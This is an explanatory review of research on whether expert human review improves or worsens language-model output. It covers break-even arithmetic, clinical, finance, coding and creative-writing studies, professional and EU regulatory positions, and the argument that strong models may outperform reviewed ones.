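# Does expert review improve or degrade the output of language models?

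## What expert review of model output is and how its effect is measured

In expert review of language model output, a language model (a program that generates text on request) produces a first version of a piece of work, and a person who knows the subject checks it before anyone relies on it. For example, doctors check model-written clinical notes, and finance professionals check model-written company briefs. The draft is the model's version before anyone has changed or commented on it. The reviewer is the person who edits, comments on, approves or overrides the draft, and the final output is whatever leaves the workflow afterwards.

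Researchers disagree about how much expert review helps. Some find that reviewers improve the draft, while others find that they make the work of strong models worse or approve errors they should have caught. Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare the final output with different baselines.

### One case, and the forms that review takes

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat but is not allowed to give any diagnosis or advice during the conversation. It then writes a message to the patient and a clinical note with the history, the probable diagnoses and a plan. An experienced primary care physician reviews both alongside the full transcript, changes whatever seems wrong, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.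 In the trial, actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The reviewing physicians did not know whether g-AMIE or a human clinician had written the note, and other physicians later rated each note both as drafted and as edited.

The physician in this case both edits drafts directly, putting their own words into the final output, and approves or rejects them. Approval or rejection is less precise, because a reviewer with only those two options must accept or reject a whole draft even if only one line is bad. Some systems let reviewers make these choices about individual suggestions. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, radiologists accept, modify or reject the model's suggestions while they type.

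Reviewers can also write comments and leave the rewriting to the model. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, had 411 finance professionals read three model-written answers to the same question about a company, pick the best, and write what they liked and what they would improve. The suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words. A model then revised the answers using the comments. For this to work, the reviewer must spot the problem and the model must fix it without breaking anything else. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) compares this kind of commenting, after which the model regenerates its whole response, with having the person correct the faulty passage and the model continue from there. One of its measures, the correctness-preserving ratio, tracks whether the parts that were already right stay correct.

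The remaining form of review is choosing between answers. Ling and colleagues tried a version of their method that used only the votes for the best answer and left a model to work out why that answer had won. The choice can also be between the model's answer and the person's own. Making that choice case by case is called routing, and it can follow a simple rule, such as "use the person's answer whenever the model's confidence is low".

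### Three conditions, and what goes missing without one of them

To find out what a review adds, a study needs to measure the same work under three conditions: the person alone, the AI alone (its unedited draft), and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two possible results. Augmentation means that the two together do better than the person alone. Complementarity, which the paper calls synergy, means that they do better together than either does alone.

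They illustrate the difference with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. That is augmentation by 14 points, and also a loss of 4 points against simply using the AI. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%, which is complementarity. (Across the 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, the average result resembled the hotel reviews.)

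A study without the AI-alone condition cannot distinguish these two situations. In the chest X-ray study just mentioned, three radiologists each reported 50 X-rays twice, once with the model's suggestions and once without. This design can show whether the suggestions help radiologists, but not whether the radiologists improve on the model's work, because nobody grades the reports the model would have written alone. Most of the literature has this gap. In an October 2026 update covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects of combining people with AI, of which only 171, under 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. They warn that the experiments with this measurement may differ systematically from the rest.

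The gap matters more as models improve. Once a model is better than the reviewer, augmentation is almost automatic, because a reviewer who approves every draft unread will outperform the same reviewer working alone.

The g-AMIE trial instead lacks a comparison with the reviewing physicians working alone, because they did not interview the same patients themselves. Raters saw both the AI's draft and the edited version, so the trial can show whether the physicians' edits improved the notes, but it cannot establish complementarity.

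### Four outcomes and a break-even point

Suppose for now that each draft and each final output is either right or wrong. A review can then have four outcomes: it keeps a right draft right, makes a right draft wrong, corrects a wrong draft, or leaves a wrong draft wrong.

Call the draft accuracy *a*, meaning the share of drafts that are right. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong drafts that come out right after review, and the preservation rate *p* is the share of right drafts that are still right after review. Review adds the drafts it fixes, (1 − *a*)*c*, and loses the drafts it spoils, *a*(1 − *p*). The net change in accuracy is

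(1 − *a*)*c* − *a*(1 − *p*).

Setting this to zero and solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy,

*c* / (*c* + 1 − *p*).

When the drafts are more accurate than that, this reviewer lowers accuracy on balance.

A hypothetical reviewer fixes 30% of wrong drafts (*c* = 0.3) and keeps 90% of right ones (*p* = 0.9). The break-even accuracy is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The table shows how this reviewer affects 100 drafts from a model that is right 70% of the time and 100 from one that is right 90% of the time.

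| Outcome | Share of all drafts | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right draft kept | *ap* | 63 | 81 |
| Right draft spoiled | *a*(1 − *p*) | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong draft fixed | (1 − *a*)*c* | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong draft passed | (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) | 21 | 7 |
| Right after review | *ap* + (1 − *a*)*c* | 72 | 84 |

The same reviewer raises the weaker model's accuracy by 2 points and lowers the stronger model's by 6, because the stronger model leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. The view that reviewers ruin good drafts therefore implies that models have passed their reviewers' break-even accuracy, and the view that reviewers accept too much implies that *c* is low.

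Reviewers can correct most of a model's errors and still lower its accuracy if they also replace enough of its right answers with wrong ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give counts from seven clinical studies of diagnostic AI, none of them about language models. In one, radiologists read knee MRI scans, recorded their own diagnosis, saw the output of a simulated AI system and then made a final decision. The AI was wrong in 306 decisions, and the radiologists ended up right in 203 of those, a correction rate of 66%. The AI was right in 1,242, and the radiologists ended up wrong in 249 of those, so the preservation rate was 80%. At these rates, the break-even accuracy, above which review makes the results worse, is about 77%. The AI was 80% accurate, and the final decisions were 3 points less accurate than the AI alone.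 In another study, endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions corrected only 42% of the AI's errors but kept nearly 95% of its right answers. The break-even accuracy was 88%, the AI was 73% accurate, and the final decisions were 7 points more accurate than the AI alone.

The same arithmetic appears in research on models that check their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the two rates stay constant over repeated rounds, accuracy converges on *c* / (*c* + 1 − *p*), whatever its starting value. A series of reviewers with the same rates as the invented one would lower the 90% model's accuracy to 84%, then to about 80%, and eventually toward 75%.

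Constant rates are a strong assumption for human reviewers, though. A better model's remaining errors are probably harder to see, which would lower *c*. A reviewer who has learned to trust the model will change fewer drafts, which raises *p* and lowers *c* further. So rates measured on one model do not reliably predict the break-even point for its successor.

### Overreliance, under-reliance and the second half of complementarity

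Two terms from research on trust in automation fit this scheme. Overreliance means accepting model output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or changing output that was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them similarly. Overreliance leads reviewers to pass wrong drafts, and under-reliance leads them to spoil right ones. The fit is slightly loose because a reviewer may notice an error and replace it with a different one, so the final output is wrong even though nobody over-relied on the model. A reviewer may also reword a right draft without making it wrong.

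Acceptance rates alone show neither problem. A reviewer who accepts 95% of drafts may be right to do so if 95% of them are correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates measures of appropriate reliance from cruder ones such as the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's.

It also helps to know what the reviewer would have answered unaided. In the knee MRI data, 103 of the AI's errors remained in the final decisions. In 21 of those cases, the radiologists had first made the right diagnosis and then changed it. In the other 82, they had been wrong from the start. All 103 count as wrong drafts passed, but telling reviewers to trust their own judgement could only have helped with the 21.

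*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures two rates similar to *c* and *p*: how often people are right on the items a model gets wrong (a little over a third, for unassisted committees of three) and how often they are right on the items it gets right. When people have not seen the model's answer, these rates measure what they could contribute to a correction, which may differ from what they do when shown a persuasive draft. The rates also help determine the most that routing items between the person and the model could gain over using the more accurate of the two alone. That maximum is the share of items that only the person gets right or the share that only the model gets right, whichever is smaller.

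A positive net change means that the final output beats the AI alone. Complementarity also requires it to beat the person alone. The invented reviewer who lifts a 70% model to 72% fails this second test if they would have been right 80% of the time starting from a blank page, because working from the AI's draft lowered their accuracy by eight points. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists scored 76% alone and 77% with the AI, which is augmentation but not complementarity, because the AI alone scored 80%. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy holds exactly when two inequalities do, one for each comparison. The inequality for the AI can be rearranged to require that the share of drafts fixed exceed the share spoiled.

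### Text that has no single right answer

Most of what language models write cannot be marked simply right or wrong. A clinical note, for example, can name the correct disease but leave out an urgent referral. For such work, researchers use a score or a distance instead of accuracy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity using losses, which measure how far the person, the AI and the team each are from the truth. The team achieves complementarity when its loss is smaller than both the person's and the AI's. This definition suits edited text because the team's answer does not have to match what either the person or the AI first proposed. The net change is then the average difference in score between the draft and the final output.

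A simpler method is to count how often edits improve the output, worsen it or make no difference. By the percentages Vedadi and colleagues report for the g-AMIE trial, physicians' edits raised the rated quality of the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43. When the same pool of physicians edited notes by human clinicians, whose diagnoses were weaker to begin with, they improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60 scenarios in one comparison group and 10 of 60 in the other. The break-even formula would predict this pattern, with ratings in place of right and wrong.

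Counting helpful and harmful revisions can give a different result from measuring distance to the correct answer, because a count gives small and large changes the same weight. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures when people and models revise guesses at the star rating behind a film review. The first is the share of helpful revisions minus the share of harmful ones, and the second is the squared distance from the true rating. Suppose three reviews each have a true rating of 7, and the drafts guess 6, 6 and 7. A reviser who changes these to 7, 7 and 4 has made two helpful revisions and one harmful one. The count shows a net gain, but the total squared error has risen from 2 to 9.

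Some studies measure how closely model output resembles expert writing. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), radiologists tried to tell model-written ultrasound reports from human ones. They were right 85% of the time when the model's reports were unedited and 46% of the time, about chance, after humans had edited them. The editing clearly made the reports look like a radiologist's work, but the test did not measure whether it made them more accurate.

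### Whose judgement counts as right

All of these measures depend on a reference expert, the person or panel whose answer or judgement serves as the standard of quality. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital trial in which the reviewers were residents with one to three years of experience, who edited chest X-ray reports drafted by a model. The reference experts were five radiologists with 8 to 15 years of experience, who graded the reports on a five-point scale. Reports that residents edited from drafts averaged 4.36, and those they wrote unaided averaged 4.12.

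The domain-knowledge gap is how far the reviewer's knowledge of the subject falls short of the reference expert's. This gap was wide by design in that trial. In the g-AMIE trial, the reviewing physicians and the physicians who rated their edits both had a median of 12 years in practice, so by that measure there was no gap. But years of practice are a rough proxy for knowledge, because experience can be relevant without fully matching the task. Ling and colleagues call their finance professionals "semi-expert" for this reason.

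The gap between the reviewer's judgment and the reference expert's affects both the correction rate, *c*, and the preservation rate, *p*. Reviewers move a draft towards what they believe, and the reference expert judges whether the change was a correction. If the two agree, changing a faulty draft raises *c*, but if they disagree, a reviewer can lower *p* by replacing an answer that they believe is wrong but the reference expert would have accepted.

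## The case that expert review improves model output

Supporters of expert review argue that people and models make different mistakes, so a person can catch some of the model's. They add that reviewers know things about the case and the client that aren't in the prompt, and that someone has to be accountable for the result. Professional bodies and EU lawmakers hold versions of this view. In experiments with finance professionals, software engineers and creative writers, output improved after expert review, although the graders in all three largely shared the reviewers' standards.

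### Why review should help

A reviewer can correct a draft only where the reviewer is right and the model is wrong. The committees in the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues showed that such cases exist. Reviewing also demands less of an expert than writing does. Ling and colleagues point out that people who critique a draft do not have to find sources or plan the text, so they can concentrate on checking it.

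The strongest argument is that experts know facts about the case that the model lacks, because this advantage does not depend on the model being weak. Suppose a model drafts tax advice for a client who is about to move abroad, and only the adviser knows about the move. A more capable model would also miss it unless it asked, but the adviser would notice the mistake at once. Reviewers could keep correcting a high share of such errors however good models become, whereas errors of reasoning become rarer and probably harder to see. The advantage shrinks if the firm gives the model the client's file and emails, but some of what an adviser knows comes from conversations that nobody wrote down.

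Accountability is a separate reason for expert review. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs someone to hold responsible, and a model cannot lose its licence or pay damages. This justifies having a reviewer even if review does not improve the average draft. Accountability affects quality only indirectly, by giving reviewers a motive to look for errors they would have to answer for.

### Professional bodies and the law

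The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* defines the term as emphasising AI's assistive role, meaning that AI should enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. When the AMA adopted its first AI policy in 2018, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld made a claim of complementarity, saying that combining AI with a human clinician can advance care in a way that "outperforms what either can do alone".

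The American Medical Association (AMA)'s survey evidence supports only the weaker claim that AI helps physicians. In 2026, more than three quarters of physicians told the AMA that AI improves their ability to care for patients, up from 65% in 2023. Those answers don't compare physicians using AI with the AI alone.

The AMA has since restated its position for newer systems. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported on an August framework in which the AMA insists that doctors remain central to patient care. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported that under an October framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, evidence must justify giving AI clinical authority. That requirement is reasonable when failures can kill, but the evidence would have to include the AI-alone condition that most studies leave out.

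The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024), which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly said that AI should enhance human intelligence, not supplant it, and should not replace physicians' decision-making. ACP's *Quick Look* at the recommendations describes their subject as predictive AI, which includes software that estimates a patient's risk of disease, so they are a poor guide to the College's views on reviewing model-written text.

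The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but the requirement does not apply yet. Under Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026), providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. All of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this part to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

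Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do but does not require evidence that their interventions help. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is different from raising average quality. A reviewer who makes five harmless sentences worse but corrects one dangerous dose has served that aim, even though most of the edits were bad.

### Comments that a model turns into revisions

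The newest of the three experiments, from November 2026, tests review by comment. Ling and colleagues collected 520 questions about publicly traded companies, such as how a firm differs from its competitors, and had three chatbots answer each one. The 411 finance professionals supplied 3,853 sets of votes and comments. For the 419 questions in the main round, a model then revised the answers in two ways:

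- In critique-guided revision, it worked from the experts' comments, with instructions to keep what they had praised and apply every concrete suggestion.
- In vote-guided revision, it saw the three answers, knew which had won, and had to find improvements from its own knowledge of good practice.

Ling's team tested the revisions on 50 questions where the experts had agreed strongly about the best answer. They asked 100 other professionals to rate the chatbot's original winning answer and its two revisions from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which. The original was harder to beat than an ordinary draft because experts had already picked it as the best of three. It averaged 6.87, compared with 7.33 for the critique-guided revision and 7.29 for the vote-guided revision. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between the two revisions was not.

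For a question about T-Mobile US's average profit margin over the past five years, all nine experts preferred the answer that presented the figures in a table. Their suggestions included putting the most recent year first and adding a chart. Ten new raters gave the original answer 5.7, the vote-guided revision 7.8 and the critique-guided revision 8.3.

Weak answers gained most from revision. Ratings rose by up to 4 points for the lowest-rated originals, hardly changed for those rated around 7 or 8, and fell by an average of 2.2 points for those rated 9 or 10. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to needless restructuring that made good answers less specific. Chance probably explains part of the pattern too. Each version received only about ten ratings per question, so some originals scored high by luck, and an equally good revision would tend to score lower.

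The method saves a great deal of expert time. Each expert needed under five minutes per question, compared with an estimated two to four hours to write an answer from scratch. In the main round, typically seven or so experts commented on each question for two to three minutes each, or about 15 to 20 minutes in total. But nobody wrote answers from scratch for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether the revised answers were as good as an expert's own.

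It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts. The experiment had no condition in which the model revised its answers without expert input, but vote-guided revision came close. The researchers told the model to add outside knowledge and best practice to the winning answers and to leave the strong parts alone. The experts contributed little beyond choosing the winner, yet vote-guided revision gained 0.42 points, compared with 0.46 for revision with written comments. Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving the model a second attempt and a good prompt.

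The comments may still have helped on some questions. The critique-guided version had the highest average on 22 of the 50, the untouched original on 18 and the vote-guided version on 10. But vote-guided revision was better at removing irrelevant material. In one case it cut a 1,643-word answer to 478 words, while the critique-guided version kept much of the digression.

### Direct edits to the draft

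In the other two experiments, experts changed the drafts themselves, and the researchers compared the results with the unedited drafts.

A software patch, a code change meant to fix a bug, can pass the tests without properly fixing the problem. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) therefore wanted a model to judge which patches were valid. For each of 50 bugs, a model used the bug report and a known correct fix to draft a rubric, a list of requirements for a valid fix. One engineer edited the draft and another checked the edits. A model then labelled 115 patches as valid or invalid, using either the draft rubrics or the edited ones.

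The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, but the median change was only 14% of the draft's length. Most of the edits were deletions. In 31 rubrics the engineers removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In 10 they loosened requirements that would have excluded correct fixes other than the known one. In 9 they removed factual errors, including invented explanations of the bug. The remaining edits clarified the scope of a fix or standardised the wording.

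The edited rubrics brought the model's labels closer to the consensus of three human raters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.38 with the draft rubrics to 0.57 with the edited ones. On the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, it rose from 0.52 to 0.75. Most of the improvement came from the model rejecting fewer valid patches. It accepted 66% of valid patches with the draft rubrics and 93% with the edited ones.

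For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, an older experiment with creative writing, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 formally trained writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting LAMP corpus contains 8,035 edits. Of these, 28% addressed awkward wording, 20% poor sentence structure, 18% unnecessary exposition and 17% clichés. One writer, for example, cut "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" to "The numbers stared back".

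Twelve of these writers later ranked unedited, writer-edited and model-edited versions of 200 paragraphs they had not seen before, without knowing how the versions differed. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited version last 60% of the time. The model-edited version usually came in between, with an average rank of 1.99, compared with about 1.5 for the writer-edited version and 2.5 for the unedited one.

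The model-edited version partly fills the gap in the finance experiment by showing what a second pass by a model can achieve. That pass relied on earlier expert work, because the prompt for each type of fault included 25 examples of writers' corrections. Even so, it improved average rank only about half as much as the writers' own edits did. The writers' larger improvement is the clearest sign in these experiments that expert reviewers added something the models could not. The models' weakness was in rewriting, because their versions ranked no higher when a writer had already marked the faulty passages.

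Those models are now more than two years old, and newer studies of editing provide only indirect evidence. Academic authors in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) made substantially fewer edits to AI-written abstracts, mainly because of textual properties such as readability. The abstracts may have needed less fixing, but fluent writing can also hide errors from an editor. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model drafts to match their own style, and only three participants said they would use such text unedited for similar tasks in future. People may well keep wanting to make these stylistic edits however good the drafts become, but an outside expert is poorly placed to judge whether they improve the text.

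### Graders who share the reviewers' standards

In all three experiments, the people who judged the improvement were much like the reviewers. The writers who ranked the LAMP paragraphs had all edited for the corpus, using the same list of typical faults. In the finance study, reviewers and raters came from the same recruitment platform, and Ling and colleagues had chosen the reviewers for their experience with business briefs rather than for deep knowledge of accounting. The ratings reflect how useful and well presented an answer seemed, so raters would have penalised a wrong profit figure introduced in revision only if they noticed it. In the study's favour, the gain from critique-guided revision was larger among raters who said the question applied to their own job (0.53 points, against 0.29 among the rest).

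The overlap is most serious in the patch study. The human raters were authors of the paper, and they labelled the patches using the edited rubrics. The model used the same rubrics as the raters only when it was given the edited versions instead of the drafts. Its agreement with the raters could therefore have risen even if the edits had been arbitrary.

In the team's own pilot, raters agreed more when they shared a rubric. When three raters each wrote their own rubrics and labelled 52 patches, their agreement was only 0.31 on a multi-rater kappa. Pairs who used the same rubric reached between 0.53 and 0.84. Raters who switched to a colleague's rubric agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels, at 0.35 to 0.49. Some of the rise from 0.38 to 0.57 therefore probably reflects the shared document. Still, removing a false account of a bug's cause, or allowing a correct fix that the draft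 had excluded, improves a rubric by almost any standard. Raters who had never seen the edited rubrics could give a cleaner estimate.

For creative writing, the choice of graders can reverse the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare human passages with model-written ones. When the models had only a prompt with examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality. The general readers favoured the models' writing on quality, choosing it 50% to 62% of the time depending on the model. The study compared separate passages rather than drafts before and after editing, but its results suggest that general readers might not have rated the LAMP writers' edits as highly as the writers rated one another's.

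Shared standards are fine if the aim is to satisfy experts of the same kind, but they limit what can be inferred because they keep the gap in domain knowledge small. A finance generalist can improve a brief in the eyes of other generalists without bringing it closer to what a leading analyst would write.

### What the successes have in common

The drafts had plenty of room for improvement. The finance answers averaged under 7 out of 10 even after experts had picked the best of three, most of the rubrics needed changes, and the LAMP writers scored the unedited paragraphs at about 5 out of 10. Reviewers had less good work to spoil in these drafts than in the stronger ones from the g-AMIE trial, where physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better.

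Reviewers could also see many of the faults just by reading the output. The finance professionals most often asked for clearer headings, summaries or tables. The engineers mostly deleted requirements that a fix did not need, and the writers replaced awkward phrases. Few of these changes required the reviewer to discover that a plausible statement was false. The reviewers were also there specifically to find things to improve, unlike a doctor who approves dozens of notes a day.

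None of the experiments was designed to test whether reviewers improve output by drawing on private knowledge. The finance questions could be answered from public information, the engineers had not written the code in question, and the writers were editing paragraphs that were not for a client. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence for the benefit of review that should last longest as models improve.

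## The case that reviewers lower the quality of strong models' output

The finance answers, rubrics and creative paragraphs that experts improved all began as drafts with obvious faults. But critics of expert review argue that once a model is better at a task than the person reviewing its work, that person's changes do more harm than good on average, even if the reviewer occasionally catches a disastrous error. The main evidence comes from an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, and from a meta-analysis of 106 older experiments. In medicine, the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors have used such evidence to argue that AI should eventually do some of a doctor's work unsupervised.

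### Why changes become riskier as models improve

Suppose a model and a reviewer answer the same yes-or-no questions. The model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer alone would be right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, made up of 27% where the model is right and 7% where the reviewer is. A reviewer who always insists on their own answer lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. One who overrides the model in a random half of the disagreements lowers it to 80%.

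To avoid making the output worse, this reviewer must be almost four times as likely to override the model when they are right as when they are wrong. If the model were right 98% of the time, they would have to be 21 times as likely. Careful, honest reviewers can therefore make the output worse by trusting their own judgement. To avoid this, they need to know when they are right, and people who are worse at a task are probably also worse at knowing that.

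The argument assumes that the model and the reviewer have the same information. It does not apply, for example, when a tax adviser reviewing the model's advice knows that the client is moving abroad and the model was not given that information.

### Professionals with 13 different models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI across models of very different strength. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most recruited through the online research platform Prolific. They needed at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and a screening survey removed about 90% of applicants. Merali randomly assigned each participant to work either without AI or with one of 13 models through a chat website. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating vendor contracts and analysing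 the results of a statistical test. Graders with over five years' experience in the relevant field marked the work out of 7.

The comparison with AI alone covers only what Merali calls non-agentic tasks, meaning analysis and writing that require no outside tools. On these tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. The models' own answers gained 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and the best models averaged more than 6. But people using AI averaged about 4.35 whether they had an early, small model or one of the strongest.

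People therefore seemed to help weak models and hurt strong ones. Submissions averaged about 4.3 whether the model scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone or between 5 and 6. Merali concludes that people can improve only output that is slightly better than their own, and pull much better output back towards their own level. If the participants count as reviewers, their review stopped helping and started hurting when the model's grade alone was a little over 4.

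It is doubtful that they count, because they had a chatbot and not a finished draft. They had to ask for the answer that would have scored 6, and some may have asked only for ideas or an outline. The averages do not measure how often someone received an excellent answer and made it worse.

The average could have stayed low even if no one made the model's answers worse. Suppose a model alone scores 5.5. If 42% of its users submitted its answer unchanged and the rest ignored it and scored 3.52, the average would be 4.35. The timings are weak evidence of such a split. Across all tasks, people with AI took only about 10% less time on average, a difference that was not statistically significant, yet their average base pay per minute was 81% higher. Base pay was the same for every accepted submission, so some people must have finished very quickly while others saved little or no time. But such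 a split cannot explain the gains with weak models, because mixing two sets of answers that each score about 3.5 cannot produce an average of 4.3, so those participants must have added something.

When designing a review process, it matters a great deal whether staff made the model's answers worse or never asked for them. Giving people a complete draft would help those who never asked for one, but it wouldn't stop others from making good drafts worse.

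The pay scheme also complicates the result. Participants earned a flat $15, which rewarded speed, and another $15 if their work scored 5 or more. With the strongest models, submitting the chatbot's answer unchanged would have been fastest and probably paid best, so haste alone cannot explain the low grades. Perhaps participants could not tell how good the answers were. They may also have rewritten the answers to disguise AI text. Work graded 0 or 1, typically because it ignored the instructions or showed evidence of bot use, earned nothing, which gave participants who knew this a reason to do so.

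The participants also weren't leading experts. Most had at least three years' experience, but their unassisted work scored far below the best models' answers. The experiment had no group of specialists who would have scored 6.5 alone, and such specialists might have improved those answers.

The estimates are also noisy. The estimated slope for people with AI is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, based on 167 submissions, with a standard error of 0.155. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.33 points to a rise of about 0.27, which would be half the rate for AI alone. The AI-alone slope comes from 109 answers by 11 models, or about ten per model. The two slopes differ by about two and a half standard errors, which would make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but that calculation overstates the precision of the estimates because it treats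 answers from the same model as independent.

Some readers of the study objected that the flat line does not look like the best fit to the plotted points. The line need not run through the middle of the points, because each point is the average for one model, whereas the regression counts every submission and adjusts for the task. One or two unusual models could still have a large influence on the line. Another regression in the paper seems to contradict the flat line, with grades on non-agentic tasks rising by 0.032 points for each month later that a model came out. Part of that rise is the benefit of having any AI at all, because this regression includes the people without AI and treats them as users of a model released in month zero.

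The experiment makes it likely that ordinary professionals using a strong chatbot produce worse work than the chatbot would alone. It is weaker evidence that giving them better models doesn't improve the quality of their work.

### Results pooled across 106 experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers far more settings. It pools 370 effects, all from experiments that included the AI-alone condition. The measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A negative value in the table means the combination did worse than the baseline.

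| Experiments included | Baseline | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | Better of person and AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | Better of person and AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between fixed options | Better of person and AI | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
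| Creating open-ended content | Better of person and AI | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most resemble review. The person and AI together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the algorithm overall are also better at deciding when to rely on it. This fits the arithmetic of disagreement, which shows that weaker reviewers need much better judgement about when to intervene.

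The method probably exaggerates the losses slightly. In a small experiment, the higher of two scores is likely to be inflated by luck, and the combination is compared with that score. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54. A bigger problem is that results varied enormously, and nearly all of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workflow.

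Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference to whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The type of participant made no significant difference either.

Editing a draft is more like creating content than choosing between fixed options, so the gain on creative tasks looks encouraging for expert review. But that gain is based on only 34 effects and could be zero, although the difference in results between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that creative work combines human insight with routine filling-in that AI can do well.

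A less encouraging possibility is that the creative tasks came out well mainly because people in the early 2020s were often better than models at open-ended work. Merali's participants also wrote open-ended reports and analyses, but their results fell below those of the strongest models. This suggests that the gap in ability between person and model matters more than the type of task.

A serious limitation is that the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, but few of its effects come with the AI-alone comparison needed here. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.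 This implies that physicians added nothing, but the critics' case requires evidence that they made the results worse.

### The proposal to let AI practise some medicine alone

Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians alone and physicians using AI at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect physicians who check the AI's work for errors to make it worse on average. Owens reported that they think AI will be ready to work autonomously in some and perhaps many medical workflows by 2030.

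Most of their evidence compares models with physicians and does not test expert review. According to Medical Economics, they cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 16% for internists who saw a subset of them. They also cite 159 simulated consultations with AMIE, a Google system related to g-AMIE. Physicians judged its history-taking favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors.

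The evidence cited for the claim that physicians worsen the output of good AI is the meta-analysis, the review of 52 clinical studies, and a diagnostic trial. In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, while physicians using it scored 76%.

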